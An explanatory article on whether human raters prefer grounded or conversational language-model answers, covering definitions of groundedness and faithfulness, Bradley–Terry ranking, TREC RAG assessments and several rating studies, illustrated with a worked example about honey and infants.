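# Do human raters prefer grounded or conversational answers from language models, and does preference track faithfulness?

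## What do "grounded", "conversational" and "faithful" mean when people rate answers?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers whether or not they have good grounds for them. To compare two models, developers often show a person an answer from each to the same question and ask which is better. Researchers call this a pairwise comparison and can use a statistical method such as the Bradley–Terry model to turn many such choices into a ranking. The people who choose, called raters or annotators, include crowd workers, students and people who know the subject well.

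Preference results are hard to interpret. Suppose a team builds an assistant that answers parents' questions from a health service's leaflets. One version copies out the relevant line of the leaflet, and another puts it in friendlier words. Raters choose the friendly version seven times out of ten. Perhaps parents like a warmer tone, or perhaps the friendly version answered the question more directly, ran longer, or added a fact that raters found useful. The team can't learn from the vote whether the leaflets support the friendly version's answers, because nobody asked the raters to judge that.

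The leaflet assistant is an example of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program finds passages in a collection of documents that seem relevant to a question, and the model uses them to write an answer, often with a citation after each sentence. The model can also draw on what it learned in training, so an answer can mix the two. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public test of such systems at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation series. Participants received 105 long queries and returned answers of at most 400 words, linking each sentence to documents. The organisers score completeness by checking which key pieces of information an answer covers. They score support separately by checking each sentence against the document it cites, and neither score measures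 whether people would like the answer.

### When a source supports an answer

The *source* is the passage or document that an answer ought to rest on. *Groundedness*, or support, is the degree to which the answer's claims appear in the source or follow from it. "Follow from" has a precise sense here. Write K for the source and u for the answer. K supports u if some non-empty part of K, call it Γ, entails u:

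Γ ⊆ K, Γ ≠ ∅, Γ ⊨ u

The last expression means that u cannot be false if Γ is true. One sentence can entail another that is worded differently. For example, "Nobody under 18 may enter" entails "A 15-year-old has to stay outside".

In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) apply the same relation, entailment, to citations, with short quotations from the source in place of Γ. It is one of five degrees of closeness to a source that they define. A sentence may reword or drop what the quotations contain, but it may not convey more. For human raters, they use a simpler test from Rashkin and colleagues' work on measuring attribution. Raters put "According to the source" in front of the answer and judge whether the result is right. "According to the notice, a 15-year-old has to stay outside" passes. "According to the notice, the rule dates from 1998" fails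 if the notice has no date on it, even if that date is correct.

Evaluators differ in how they score answers that are only partly supported. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), human and model judges grade each sentence as having full support if the cited passage backs all of its information, partial support if it backs some, and no support if it backs none. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. It tests models on requests about a long document and counts a whole response as "not accurate" if it contains a single ungrounded claim. An answer with nine supported sentences and one unsupported sentence would therefore get a high score under the TREC grades and a zero under FACTS.

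Support also isn't enough to make a good answer. In *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots*, Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues (2023) imagine a conversation about European countries in which someone asks for the capital of Spain and the system replies "Castellano", a name for the Spanish language. They count the reply as grounded if the word occurs in the source, but not as *faithful*, because a faithful reply must also answer the question and follow from the dialogue. Their formal definition adds to the entailment above the condition that, given the dialogue so far, H, the reply u must have an explicature E(H, u), the full meaning that a reader recovers from context.

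In this example, "Castellano" can be understood to mean that the capital of Spain is Castellano, so the formula on its own is more lenient than the instructions. But that full sentence would fail the "according to" test against any sensible document about capitals. Whether a rater calls the reply grounded therefore depends on whether they look for the bare word or the full sentence. Rating instructions need to specify which, because two studies that choose differently will report different rates of groundedness for the same answers.

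A model can avoid unsupported claims by making hardly any claims. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a research report, and is told only that wind is clean and renewable but has some challenges. The report supports all of this, but the answer is nearly useless. They therefore disqualify a response when all three of their judge models find that it fails the request. Doing so lowered scores by 1–5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The later version of the test, in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps the same prompts and updates the judge models.

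*Factual correctness* means that a claim is true in the world, whatever the source contains. In *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026) used Google's NotebookLM to turn the 2017 research paper "Attention Is All You Need" into a podcast-style conversation. The transcript mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. That is true, but the paper cannot support it because ChatGPT did not exist in 2017. An answer can also be fully grounded but false, for example if it repeats a misprint from a leaflet it was based on.

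Terms vary between papers, so anyone comparing their percentages has to read the rating instructions rather than rely on the labels. Dutta and colleagues write "faithfulness" for what Chiesurin and colleagues call groundedness, while Jacovi and colleagues write "factuality with respect to given context".

These terms all describe how an answer relates to something outside the rater. *Perceived faithfulness* is how faithful a rater believes an answer to be, and a rater can form that belief without opening the source. In one experiment, Chiesurin and colleagues showed people only the dialogue and asked which of two responses they trusted more. *Preference* depends even less on the source. In another task, the researchers gave people the source passage but asked only which response they preferred, with "both" and "none" as options. The recorded choice doesn't show whether a rater read the passage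 carefully or ignored it.

### One question, four answers

A *conversational answer* is one that a system has reworded, shortened, extended or adjusted in tone to suit the person asking. Łajewska (2025), in *Grounded and Transparent Response Generation for Conversational Information-Seeking Systems*, describes the task as synthesising retrieved passages into a coherent, informative response. She lists "natural" and "grounded" as separate qualities that such a response should have, along with "correct", "complete" and "transparent", and an answer can be natural without being grounded, or the reverse.

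A leaflet contains this passage: "Do not give honey to a child under 12 months, raw or baked into other food. Most children can have honey after their first birthday." A mother asks: "My daughter is nine months old. Can she have a muffin with honey in it?" Here are four possible answers.

| Answer | Conversational? | Does the leaflet support it? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quotation:** "Do not give honey to a child under 12 months, raw or baked into other food." | No | Yes | Yes |
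| **Plain reply:** "Not yet, sorry. At nine months she's too young for honey, even baked into a muffin. Most children can have it once they turn one." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Botulism reply:** "Not yet, sorry. At nine months she's too young for honey, even baked into a muffin. Honey can carry spores that cause botulism in babies, and an oven doesn't reliably kill them." | Yes | In part | Yes |
| **Cheerful reply:** "Yes, go ahead! Baking makes honey safe, so a honey muffin is a lovely treat for a nine-month-old. Enjoy!" | Yes | No, it contradicts the leaflet | No |

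The plain reply uses the girl's age, which isn't in the leaflet, but the mother supplied it. Jacovi and colleagues would accept this because they count a claim as grounded if it rests on anything in the prompt, including the user's request. The last sentence of the botulism reply is true and arguably the most useful thing a parent could read here, but nothing in the leaflet entails it. TREC judges would give that sentence no support and the sentence before it full support, while Jacovi and colleagues would fail the whole response.

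Whether an answer is grounded and whether it is conversational are therefore separate questions. Three of the four answers are conversational, and their support ranges from complete to none. An answer can also be formal and unfaithful: "Honey is suitable from six months" has the dry style of a leaflet but contradicts this one. A rater who takes a flat, official tone as a sign of faithfulness would wrongly judge that answer to be faithful.

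The team can learn more from some pairs of replies in this example than from others. The leaflet supports both the plain reply and the quotation, so if raters prefer the plain reply, their choice reflects wording, fit or content, not a taste for unsupported claims. The plain reply and the botulism reply differ only in the last sentence, so a vote between them mainly shows how raters treat a true addition from outside the source, though the botulism reply is also a little longer. The quotation and the botulism reply differ in both tone and information, so if the botulism reply wins, the team cannot tell which difference was responsible. Real systems mostly produce pairs of this mixed kind. If a friendly model also tends to add more from outside the source, its wins will coincide with lower support even if no rater wanted an unsupported sentence.

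### The other meaning of "grounding"

Linguists and psychologists used "grounding" in a different sense long before RAG existed. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use it for the process by which people in conversation establish that they have understood each other. In one recorded exchange they analyse, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara repeats "have a car?" and answers no only after Alan confirms. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara showed that she had understood it.

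In this model, each contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, a speaker says something. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of having understood it. The contribution is complete when both believe the partner has understood well enough "for current purposes", which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. They describe three common kinds of positive evidence: acknowledgments such as "uh huh", a relevant next turn (an answer that fits the question), and continued attention, for example through eye contact.

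Grounding in this sense doesn't involve a document, so two people can ground a falsehood as long as each knows what the other meant. The cheerful reply about the honey muffin repeats the mother's own words, "muffin" and "nine-month-old", which shows that the system processed her question. Chiesurin and colleagues call this repetition of the user's words lexical alignment and treat it as a signal of conversational grounding. They warn that a system can give many such signals without being any more faithful to its source, and they worry that the signals lead people to trust content that doesn't deserve it.

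Recent tests of conversational systems cover several senses of "grounded". *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), a study of simulated patients for medical training, measures "conversational grounding" as the similarity in meaning between a patient's reply and the clinician's preceding remark, so a false but relevant reply would score well. *NC-Bench* (2026) covers the repair part of Clark and Brennan's account, with categories that include repeating a turn for a user who misheard it and paraphrasing one for a user who misunderstood it. *InteractionBench* (2026) is closer to the document sense, but it tests replies against the earlier conversation instead of a document. In one test, a user who has never named a store asks which store to go to. The correct reply is that the user hasn't said yet, and a voice system that names a store fails, however fluent its answer.

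### Greetings, analogies and embellishments

Conversational answers contain a good deal of text that makes no claim, or only partly makes one, so raters need a rule for handling it. Some evaluators exclude such text, so a friendly opening doesn't count against an answer. In one of the judge prompts that Jacovi and colleagues tested, the context states that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits, and the response ends with "Enjoy your fruit!" The model judge must label that sentence as needing no attribution, along with greetings, opinions, questions and disclaimers. Worledge and colleagues likewise treat "Great question!" as filler that needs no citation, but expect citations for every sentence with a factual claim.

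An analogy such as "Think of it like a seat belt: most days you don't need it" is harder to classify, because it is neither a greeting nor quite a factual claim. Under those guides, raters have to decide for themselves.

Dutta and colleagues took a stricter line in the podcast study, where the conversational form is the whole point of the product. They generated two-speaker transcripts, with a host who asks and an expert who explains, from about 1,500 academic, legal, policy, financial and medical documents. To check their model judge, they had 10 student annotators rate 328 turns against the source documents on a five-point scale:

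| Score | What the turn is like |
|---|---|
| 5 | The source explicitly supports every claim and question, with no extrapolation |
| 4 | The source explicitly supports the core claims; any inferences are very minor and stay within the scope of the source |
| 3 | Connected to the source, but with unsupported claims, applications or examples |
| 2 | Related to the source, but with several significant unsupported claims, even if plausible |
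| 1 | Contradicts the source, or has nothing to do with it |

They also told the annotators to penalise unsupported extrapolations and "conversational embellishments not grounded in the document". The seat-belt analogy would probably lower a turn's score to 3, because it is an example that the source does not mention. In one transcript based on environmental science coursework, the host asks why understanding human impacts on the environment is so important. Dutta and colleagues treat this as drift away from the document, whereas Jacovi and colleagues' prompt would exempt it because it is a question.

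The instruction penalizes unsupported embellishments, not a conversational manner. But a hurried annotator could miss the difference and mark down chattiness itself, which would make conversational turns look less faithful partly because of the instruction's wording. The annotators agreed with each other reasonably well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), though they could still have shared a misreading.

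A flat contradiction and an irrelevant remark both get a 1, which matters for uses where safety is a concern. A transcript's score is the mean over its turns, so one contradiction among nineteen perfect turns still yields 4.8 out of 5. With GPT-4o as judge, the highest-scoring model was GPT-4o itself, which averaged 3.89. All of the models tested are old by now. Averages were lowest for academic documents, at 3.38, and highest for policy documents, at 4.05. Unsupported material was common at an average of 3.89, but we can't tell from that average whether the material was harmless detail or contradicted the document.

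Dutta and colleagues then tried to make the transcripts more faithful to their sources while keeping the podcast form. A second model flagged unfaithful turns as they appeared, and the generating model rewrote each one using only facts stated in the source, under instructions to keep the conversation natural. On documents from unfamiliar fields, this raised GPT-4o's average faithfulness score from 4.0 to 4.4, with little loss in how much of the document the transcript covered. The transcripts were still dialogues between a host and an expert, so improving faithfulness did not require quoting the source. The researchers scored faithfulness and coverage but did not ask anyone which version they preferred, so it is unknown whether listeners would enjoy the rewritten transcripts as much.

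## How do raters' choices become a ranking, and does the method change the winner?

Suppose the leaflet team wants to know which of its four replies about the honey muffin parents like best. It could show each parent two replies and ask which is better. Four replies make six pairs, eight make 28, and n make n(n − 1)/2. The number of pairs grows quickly, but each choice is simple, and nobody has to decide what "4 out of 5" means.

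Other designs collect more information per screen. In a full ranking, a parent puts all four replies in order, which settles all six pairs but is hard work when the answers are long. *Best–worst scaling* asks only for the best and worst of a set. With four replies, this settles five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. A common scoring method gives a reply +1 each time someone picks it as best and −1 each time someone picks it as worst. On a rating scale, a parent scores each reply separately, for example from 1 to 5.

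Comparisons can't show whether any of the replies is good enough to publish, because a parent who prefers the quotation to the cheerful reply may dislike both. Ratings show this roughly, but one parent's 3 may be another's 4. Researchers can use any of these designs to ask either "Which do you prefer?" or "Which does the leaflet support better?"

### What ties do to the totals

Some pairs are too close for raters to pick a winner. Suppose 100 parents compare the plain reply with the botulism reply. Thirty choose the plain reply, 20 choose the botulism reply, and 50 call it a tie. If the team drops the ties, the plain reply wins 60% of the votes, but if it counts each tie as half a win for each reply, the figure is 55%. Counting ties as half wins is common. *SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament between coding agents, does it, and so do Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) when they compare their own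 systems in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*.

Under the half-win rule, "both" and "neither" have the same effect on the ranking because each leaves the gap between two replies unchanged. But a team that merges them into "tie" can't tell whether parents liked both replies or neither of them, and could end up publishing the better of two bad answers.

Raters also differ in how readily they choose the neutral option. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025), three experts re-judged 30 pairs that crowd workers had found hard to decide. The experts chose the neutral option more often, while the crowd workers tended to avoid it and so disagreed with each other more. A low number of ties may therefore reflect the raters' habits as much as any real difference between the answers.

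### The Bradley–Terry model

With two systems, the share of wins is enough. With ten systems, some will have faced stronger opponents than others, and many pairs may never have met. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving each system a single strength score. If system A has score a and system B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The further a rises above b, the closer the probability gets to 1.

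The leaflet team's friendly version beat the copying version seven times out of ten. The odds are 7 to 3, and the gap in scores is the natural logarithm of those odds, ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. If the copying version beats an older version of the assistant six times out of ten, the gap between them is ln(6/4) ≈ 0.41. With the copying version set at 0, the friendly version scores 0.85 and the older one scores −0.41. The gap between those two is about 1.25, so the model predicts that the friendly version would beat the older one 78% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

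If the team does compare them and the friendly version wins only 65% of the votes, no set of three scores fits all the results exactly, so the fitting program looks for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Because the model places all the systems on one line from weak to strong, it fits badly if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This can happen when they judge one pair mainly on tone and another on content.

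Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 5 to every score changes none of the probabilities. Scores from two separate fits are therefore not comparable unless something links them. Many public rankings also rescale the scores, as chess ratings do, so that a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. On that scale, the friendly version's lead of 0.85 would be about 147 points.

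### Adding length and other features

The friendly version may win partly because it runs longer. To estimate how much length matters, analysts add a term for it:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + β(x_A − x_B))))

Here x_A and x_B are the lengths of the two answers, and the program estimates β and the scores together from the votes. If the friendly version's answers are 20 words longer on average and β is 0.2 for every 10 words, length accounts for about 0.4 of the lead of 0.85. With the remaining lead of 0.45, the friendly version would win about 61% of the time against an answer of equal length, instead of 70%.

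Analysts can enter reading level, bulleted lists or position on the screen in the same way, and analyses of Search Arena, a large collection of votes on search-equipped models, have included terms for citations. The leaflet team could also have separate checkers score each answer for support and enter that score. A β near zero for support would suggest that votes aren't related to support when the other features are equal.

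The method needs answers in which the features vary independently. If the friendly version is exactly 20 words longer on every question, the program can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the friendly version. A length term can also remove credit for something raters were right to value, such as an extra sentence with the one fact a parent needed.

### The same texts, judged four ways

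In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues tested whether the choice of method affects the ranking. They gave four models a short intranet text about listening tests, in which people judge audio quality, and asked why such tests take place. The models were GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Luminous Base, all of which are now old. The researchers kept one good answer and one bad answer from each model, eight in total.

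Twenty people judged the texts with the source on the screen, five people for each of four methods. Three of the groups judged ten qualities, including fluency, completeness and "context adherence", which is close to groundedness as defined above. The best–worst group judged only two broad ones, honesty and comprehensibility. The other two of the study's six methods, interviews and written comments, produced remarks instead of scores. The totals over all the qualities that each group judged were:

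| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice (wins) | GPT-4, 333 | Luminous, 249 | Llama, 226 | Mistral, 215 |
| Five-point rating (mean) | GPT-4, 3.94 | Llama, 2.89 | Luminous, 2.81 | Mistral, 2.72 |
| Yes or no to each quality ("yes" answers) | GPT-4, 77 | Llama, 53 | Luminous, 51 | Mistral, 46 |
| Best–worst scaling (net score) | GPT-4, 44 | Mistral, −6 | Llama, −15 | Luminous, −23 |

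GPT-4 ranks first under every method, but the order below it changes. Best–worst scaling used a shorter list of qualities, which may explain some of the difference in its ranking. Popp and colleagues write that Mistral came last under every method, but their totals put it second under best–worst scaling. The correlations they report between methods are consistent with the totals but not with that statement.

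Even GPT-4's first place depends on the researchers' decision to pool each model's good and bad answers into one score. GPT-4's bad answer was only wordy, while Mistral's repeated one phrase over and over and Luminous's was a column of letters. In the pairwise group, the good answers from Luminous, Llama and Mistral each won more comparisons than either of GPT-4's answers. A developer who could filter out broken answers before anyone saw them would therefore choose a different model based on the same votes.

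On context adherence, the criterion that matters most here, Luminous came second in pairwise choice, with 31 wins to Llama's 28, but last on the five-point scale, with 2.4 to Llama's 2.8. Luminous's good answer stays very close to the source, which supports all of it. Llama's good answer adds that the results can show which technology gives the best audio quality, which the source does not contain. The Luminous answer won the most side-by-side comparisons of all eight answers, but raters who scored answers one at a time gave it 3.8 and the Llama answer 4.4.

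Different people used each method, and with five in a group, one or two careful readers could produce the difference. The result therefore doesn't establish that side-by-side comparison helps people notice unsupported additions.

Pairwise choice was also the slowest method, taking 61 minutes on average, compared with 26 for ratings. Three of the five people who did it found it tedious or exhausting, and some skimmed. Skimming is a particular problem when raters judge whether an answer is supported, because they can easily miss an unsupported clause in an otherwise accurate answer.

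### Which question the raters answer

The wording of the question can also change the winner. Gienapp and colleagues built the CrowdRAG-25 collection around topics from the 2024 TREC evaluation. Each topic has three responses by people and three by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, one each as a bulleted list, an essay and a news article. Across 65 topics, crowd workers compared 1,352 pairs of these responses. Five workers judged each pair on seven questions, for a total of 47,320 judgements.

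Raters answered six questions about specific qualities, such as which response "better answers the query" or "is easier to follow", and could give a neutral answer. For the seventh question, they had to choose which response was better overall. The researchers then ranked the six responses to each topic from 6 (best) to 1 (worst), using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that handles ties.

GPT-4o's responses averaged a grade of 4.2 overall, against 2.8 for the human ones. But the winner between the human bulleted lists and GPT-4o's essays depended on the criterion. The lists scored higher on ease of following (4.2 to 3.1), and the essays scored higher on consistency of style (4.2 to 3.2) and overall (4.0 to 3.3). A team that asked only which response was easier to follow would have picked the lists.

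Overall preference correlated most strongly with answering the query, at a Kendall's tau of 0.52 (1 means that two sets of judgements always agree in direction, and 0 means no association). The correlation was weaker for ease of following, at 0.37, and consistency of style, at 0.36, so raters weren't choosing on the quality of the prose alone. They also distinguished between some of the questions, since the correlation between covering more aspects of a topic and being easier to follow was only 0.18. However, each rater answered all seven questions about the same pair, so a general liking for one response may have influenced their other answers.

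Workers agreed more when comparing two responses than when rating one at a time. In a smaller trial, workers rated single responses on four-point scales, and their agreement remained about half the pairwise level after the researchers corrected both figures for unreliable workers. The order of the responses in each pair had almost no effect on agreement.

None of the seven questions was about whether the sources supported the response. Gienapp and colleagues left out consistency with the sources and factual correctness because judging either requires comparing the response closely with other texts. They describe the questions on coverage and on answering the query as being about "groundedness", but a worker could answer those without opening a document. The human-written bulleted lists had the most wording copied from the sources, and workers ranked them below GPT-4o's reworded lists, 3.3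 against 4.9 overall. Nobody checked whether the sources still supported the reworded claims.

### Putting the source in front of raters

Raters who can't see the source can judge whether an answer is supported only from the answer itself and what they already know. A parent who has heard that babies shouldn't eat honey would reject the cheerful reply even without seeing the leaflet, but one who hasn't might find it charming. The trust experiment by Chiesurin and colleagues has the same limit, because it could show which answers seemed trustworthy but not which ones people would have chosen after checking.

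Showing raters the source creates a different difficulty. Many participants in the study by Popp and colleagues were unsure at first whether to reward an answer for reproducing the source or for answering the question. One called having to compare the source, question and answer a "triangle of comparison". These participants had named qualities and written definitions to guide them, and a supervisor in the room to ask. A rater who sees the same screen with only "Which do you prefer?" has to decide alone what to reward, and two raters may decide differently.

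The leaflet team could show the leaflet to a random half of its parents and not to the rest. If the cheerful reply does well only among parents who weren't shown the leaflet, its appeal depends on their not knowing what the leaflet contains.

### Asking for two judgements on one screen

A team that wants to know whether people prefer the better-supported answer needs judgements of both preference and support. The simplest way is to ask each rater for both at once. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) did this with a different pair of questions in *Too Good to Be Real?*. They paired answers that people had posted on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit with AI answers to the same questions. One hundred students saw each pair, without knowing which answer was which, and chose the answer that looked more like the work of a real user and the one they would rather "like or endorse".

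The researchers tested three kinds of AI answer and took the majority view of each pair:

| AI answers | Judged more human-like | Preferred | Pairs where the two majorities differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from a plain request | 6.7% | 60.4% | 56.7% |
| Written with a real answer as an example | 25.4% | 63.4% | 45.5% |
| Rewritten to remove over-explained passages | 31.1% | 67.4% | 43.9% |

In the first row's 134 pairs, the students mistook the AI answer for the human one about nine times but preferred it about 81 times. So people can prefer an answer even when they recognise that it lacks a quality they might be expected to want. The same could be true of support from a source, but we can't tell from this study because the answers had no source to check against.

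Zhang and colleagues warn that putting both questions on one page may have let the first influence students' answers to the second. This influence could have gone either way. A student who had just picked out the human answer might feel some loyalty to it, but some students may have taken the instruction to treat the judgements as separate as a hint that their two answers ought to differ.

A parent who has just marked the last sentence of the botulism reply as missing from the leaflet may hesitate to name that reply as their favourite, even if they would have chosen it a minute earlier. The questionnaire would then have created an apparent preference for supported answers.

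Using two separate groups avoids this, but then no one can tell whether the same person holds both views. That would not have mattered for the figures in the table, which compare the majority on one question with the majority on the other. Fifty students could have answered the first question and another fifty the second. Each student would have made half as many judgements, and each question would have had 50 judgements per pair instead of 100.

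### Making raters look for evidence first

A team can also have raters search for evidence before they vote. The 2026 round of the TREC evaluation provides an imperfect comparison of this kind. Systems had to answer 119 long requests with cited reports of up to 1,024 words, drawing on more than 550 million documents. Assessors at NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, then compared reports side by side in two batches.

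In the first batch, on 17 requests, they judged the reports as a whole. In the second, on 25 other requests, they first went through documents and listed the facts that a good answer should contain, which TREC calls nuggets. An answer's *coverage* is the share of these nuggets it contains, much like the completeness score that Upadhyay and colleagues describe for 2025.

Zendel and colleagues at RMIT University in Melbourne entered seven systems and report what happened to two of them. One ran on GLM-5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

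| | GLM-5 system | Sol system |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1: preference score | 1212.8 | 1062.7 |
| Batch 1: coverage of essential items | 0.853 | 0.892 |
| Batch 1: coverage of all items | 0.821 | 0.887 |
| Batch 2: preference score | 1049.0 | 1124.7 |
| Batch 2: coverage of essential facts | 0.550 | 0.684 |
| Batch 2: coverage of all facts | 0.605 | 0.702 |

The preference scores come from a Bradley–Terry model fitted separately to each batch, so only the gaps between scores within a batch are meaningful. If a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds, as is usual, the GLM-5 system's lead in the first batch corresponds to winning about 70% of direct comparisons, and the Sol system's lead in the second corresponds to about 61%.

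Holistic assessors thus favoured the system that covered less, preferring it on 13 of the 17 requests. This is unlikely to be chance. If the systems were equally good, each request's margin would be equally likely to favour either one, but flipping the margins at random produces an average as large as the real one only 0.6% of the time (p = 0.006). On a request about school safety, the GLM-5 report contained a quarter of the essential items and won 13 of its 14 comparisons. The Sol report contained three quarters of them and won six, with two ties.

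The GLM-5 reports may have won because they were easier to read. They averaged 805 words and 22 words per sentence, compared with 951 and 35 for the Sol reports. A standard readability formula put them at grade 16 and the Sol reports at grade 22. But the GLM-5 system didn't win by more on the requests where its advantage in readability or length was greater. Its reports were easier to read on all 17 requests, so the data can't separate the effect of readability from that of tone, structure or any other consistent difference between the two systems. For the same reason, a length term can't isolate the effect of length when one system always writes longer answers.

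In the second batch the assessors leaned the other way, but there is only weak evidence that looking for facts caused the change. Writing down facts first could have made assessors more likely to notice when a report lacked them, but randomly flipping the directions would produce a margin that large 11% of the time (p = 0.110). The requests also differed, and the Sol system's advantage in coverage was larger on them, so assessors might have preferred it under either procedure.

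The GLM-5 system also lost one of the 25 requests because of a software fault. A reviewing step had instructed the model to add a citation to the opening sentence of its 922-word report. The model returned only that sentence, 21 words long, and the program accepted it in place of the report. The sentence lost all eight of its comparisons. To isolate the effect of looking for evidence, the organisers would have to give the same reports to two randomly chosen groups of assessors and have only one group list facts first.

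### Coverage is not support

The coverage score measures whether a report contains a fact, not whether the cited document supports it. A model could supply the fact from memory, cite an irrelevant document, and score just as high. So the first batch doesn't show that assessors preferred a less supported report.

The limited evidence on citations points the other way. In pre-submission tests on different requests, a model judge gave the GLM-5 system 0.667 out of 2 for references and citations and an early run of the Sol system 0, though the Sol score is based on only nine checks. Separate citation checks in the same tests also found weaknesses that the model judge's pairwise preferences had not reflected.

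Another entry in the 2026 round put far more effort into support. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts single facts from documents and turns each one into a sentence of 12 to 28 words, which may cite only the documents the fact came from. A second model checks every citation and deletes those that don't support their sentence. On practice requests, this raised citation precision, roughly the share of citations that support their sentence, from 0.725 to 0.926. The checker deleted citations but left the sentences in place, so 24% of the sentences in the submitted reports had no citation.

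Assessors gave this system preference scores of 975 in the first batch and 940 in the second, well below both RMIT systems. Irankhah and colleagues note that the method can produce a list of facts with weak transitions and little synthesis. They had expected some conflict between fact-counting and human preference, since counting facts favours dense reports, while a person comparing two reports may also value organisation and direct advice.

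The assessors did not necessarily dislike close attention to sources, because the system's reports lacked content as well as flow. In the first batch, they scored 0.536 for coverage of essential items, against a median of 0.716 for all entries. The official results that the two teams report include scores for preference and coverage but not for support, so we can't tell from the votes whether assessors noticed which reports had the better evidence.

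## Do people prefer close quotation or a reworked answer?

The TREC votes don't show whether raters preferred an answer for its wording or its content. Separating the two requires answers that rest on the same evidence but reword it to different degrees. Worledge and colleagues built such a set in 2024. Their raters found reworked answers more useful than quotations but took longer to check them against the sources.

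### Five degrees of closeness

The scale runs from *extractive* answers, which consist of the source's own words, to *abstractive* ones, which a model composes more freely. Write u for a sentence or short passage of the answer and Q for the source quotes that it cites. Q ⇒ u means that the quotes entail u. Q ⇔ u means that each entails the other, so they carry the same information. Here are the five degrees, with answers to the mother's question about the honey muffin:

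| Degree | Relation to the quotes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | u is itself a quote | The leaflet's passage on honey, copied out whole |
| Quoted | Q ⇔ u, with each quote inside quotation marks in u | The leaflet's advice is: "Do not give honey to a child under 12 months, raw or baked into other food." |
| Paraphrased | Q ⇔ u | Babies under a year old shouldn't have honey, either raw or baked into food. |
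| Entailed | Q ⇒ u | No, a nine-month-old is too young for a honey muffin. |
| Abstractive | Q ⇒ the cited claims in u, but u may contain other claims | No, a nine-month-old is too young for a honey muffin, because honey can carry botulism spores. |

A paraphrase has to keep all the information in the quotes, so it can't leave out irrelevant details or draw conclusions. An entailed answer can do both, as long as the quotes support every claim it makes. Only an abstractive answer may go beyond what the quotes support.

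### What the raters saw

Worledge and colleagues used 480 questions of four kinds: ordinary Google searches, similar searches prefixed with "Explain to a third-grader", questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and consumers' health questions. GPT-4 wrote a quoted answer to each question, then rewrote it as paraphrased, entailed and abstractive answers, so the four versions share a core of evidence.

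There were three other systems, making seven in total. One listed the source passages, like a page of search results. In another, GPT-4 answered from memory, and a Google tool then searched for sources to cite. The last was the public version of Google's Gemini in August and September 2024, with citations from its "Double-check response" button.

The researchers recruited 31 crowd workers who had passed a screening task. The workers scored each answer separately, rather than choosing between a quotation and a rewording. They first rated each answer's fluency and perceived utility from 1 to 3, with the citation markers removed. They then saw the markers and judged *citation precision* (whether a citation supports at least one claim in its sentence) and *citation coverage* (whether a sentence's citations together support all of it). Citation coverage is separate from the TREC score for how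 many key facts a report contains.

Fluency and perceived utility rose as the answers moved away from quotation. Citation coverage fell:

| Answer | Average words | Citations per cited sentence | Citation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 85% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 76% |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 34 | 3.14 | 43.4% |
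| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 15.0% |

The top four coverage figures are calculated from the study's counts of failed sentences. The bottom two are the published averages, which leave out filler sentences.

Citation precision was between 95% and 100% for the versions GPT-4 built from quotes, and clearly lower for the two systems at the bottom of the table. Those two often cited a page that shared keywords with the sentence but didn't support it. In one case, a system cited a style guide for ISO standards to support a sentence about why people use plain English.

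Gemini's 15% figure measures how much of an answer a reader could check through its citations, not how much of it has support. Sentences with no citation at all made up 84% of Gemini's failures. Such a sentence may be true, and some web page may well support it.

The same gap appears in one of the study's examples, which asks whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. The quoted answer strings together four quotations about the films and their directors but never answers yes or no. The entailed answer opens with "No" and gives the directors' nationalities, Argentine and British. It cites quotes 1, 3 and 4, although quote 2 is the one that gives the first director's nationality. A strict rater would fail that sentence on citation coverage, even though the quotes GPT-4 was working from fully support it.

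### Where "over 200%" comes from

Worledge and colleagues report in their abstract that perceived utility improved by "as much as 200%", and in their results that it improved by "over 200%". On a scale from 1 to 3, an average rating can rise by at most 200%, which happens only if every rater gives one system a 1 and the other a 3. "Over 200%" therefore can't be the percentage increase in the average rating.

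The researchers plot the average ratings without printing the values and don't explain how they calculated the 220% increase. They may have shifted the scale to start at 0. A rise from 0.5 to 1.6 on a 0–2 scale would be 220%, but the same ratings on the original 1–3 scale would go from 1.5 to 2.6, a rise of 73%. The researchers may instead have compared the shares of answers that earned the top mark, where a rise from 25% to 80% would also be 220%.

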